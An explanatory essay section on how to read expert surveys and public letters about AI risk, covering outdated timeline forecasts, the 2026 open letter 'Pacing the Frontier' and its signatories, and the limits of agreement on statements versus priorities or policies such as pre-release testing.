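In 2025, experts still disagreed about how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quartile of the LEAP panel's forecasts was 81% and the bottom quartile was 30%. AI met that standard about a year later.

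Other forecasts from 2023 may not have been too cautious. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, so success there doesn't show that a robot can wire a house. Researchers have also been too optimistic at times. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected. We therefore can't judge from the Riemann hypothesis alone how wrong the 2047 forecast for machines that outperform humans at everything will turn out to be.

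But it does weaken the 2023 survey as a guide to how urgent researchers think safety is today. Most respondents didn't consider the alignment problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Researchers who gave that answer because very capable AI seemed decades away would now have a good reason to reconsider, while those who gave it because nobody knew how to make progress on alignment would have less reason to. Grace and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so there is no simple way to adjust the old answers for the new dates.

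Some answers go out of date more slowly than others because they depend less on when AI reaches a milestone. That timing has little effect on views about whether companies are responsible for the harm their systems cause, but a large effect on views about the right speed of development or the best use of the next two years.

A forecasting survey can become dated before it closes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. In one question, respondents forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result so far was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to the benchmark,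 so people who answered in mid-May had different evidence from those who answered in April.

### What a signature shows

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) provides more recent evidence about people inside AI companies. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. They wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technical methods and governance systems. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

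The letter shows that some people with detailed knowledge of the technology worry about the pace of AI and want these tools, including some who are neither junior staff nor safety specialists. A signature is stronger evidence of conviction than an answer in an anonymous survey, because colleagues, employers and journalists can see it.

But we can't tell from the letter how common the view is. The signatories are 12% of the companies' AI employees if there are 10,000 of them, and 2% if there are 50,000. Neither percentage is an estimate of support, because nobody recorded how many people read the letter and refused to sign. The list would be the same whether all the other employees agreed but hadn't heard of the letter, or all disagreed.

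Because signatures are public, the count may also overstate or understate agreement. An Anthropic employee might have felt encouraged to sign because the chief executive and several co-founders had. Someone at another company might have agreed with the letter but not signed, to avoid annoying a manager. By September, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories. The additional 215 could have changed their minds, or they could equally have always held this view and heard about the letter late.

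The Center for AI Safety's statement is a useful comparison because people have both signed it and answered polls about it. It was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and hundreds of prominent signatures probably helped. But nobody could have inferred from the signatures that 70% of American voters would agree with the statement, or that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates would. To find out how many AI company employees support the July letter, a pollster would need to ask a random sample of them, anonymously, whether they agree with its request, and include "disagree" and "not sure" among the answers.

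### Agreeing on a sentence, a ranking or a course of action

People who agree with the same statement may agree on little else. Before the Harvard talk, 43% of the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%, while 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, so at least 36% must have done both. Like people who thought catastrophe was almost certain, they agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but the two groups might accept very different sacrifices to reduce it.

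Practitioners agree much less on how to rank their concerns. In the Delphi study, each expert could choose three top concerns out of 24, and the most popular got only 26.8%. In the UCL survey, the most common worry appeared in about one answer in ten. These results are compatible with the 70% who wanted more safety research, because people who want more research can have different problems in mind. Suppose 70 out of 100 researchers want more, of whom 25 are thinking of false information, 20 of cyberattacks, 15 of biased software and 10 of systems that escape human control. A government that doubled its budget for research on keeping systems under human control could cite the support of all 70, although only 10 had that work in mind.

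Experts can also agree on a problem without agreeing on what to do about it. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI and its governance by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but more than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. One expert might conclude that regulators need much more money, and another that governments should abandon detailed rules and rely on the courts to punish harm afterwards.

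The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on a narrow request. They asked for the means to slow AI development, which leaves open whether and when anyone should use them. Their personal comments differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

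People can agree on what to do without agreeing on what worries them most. An official who fears biological weapons and a researcher who fears losing control of AI may both want powerful models tested before release. The technical specialists surveyed in 2024 and 2025 favored testing and monitoring for dangerous abilities, and 74% of the national security professionals rated testing and evaluation highly as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. Testing is therefore one of the most promising areas for practical agreement between these groups.

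The surveys don't cover the hardest decision, which is what to do when a model fails a test. A developer could fix the problem and release the model anyway, or a government could block it for months while a foreign competitor catches up. To find out whether practitioners really agree, surveyors would have to ask who should be able to stop a release, for how long, and whether their answers would change if other countries refused to do the same.
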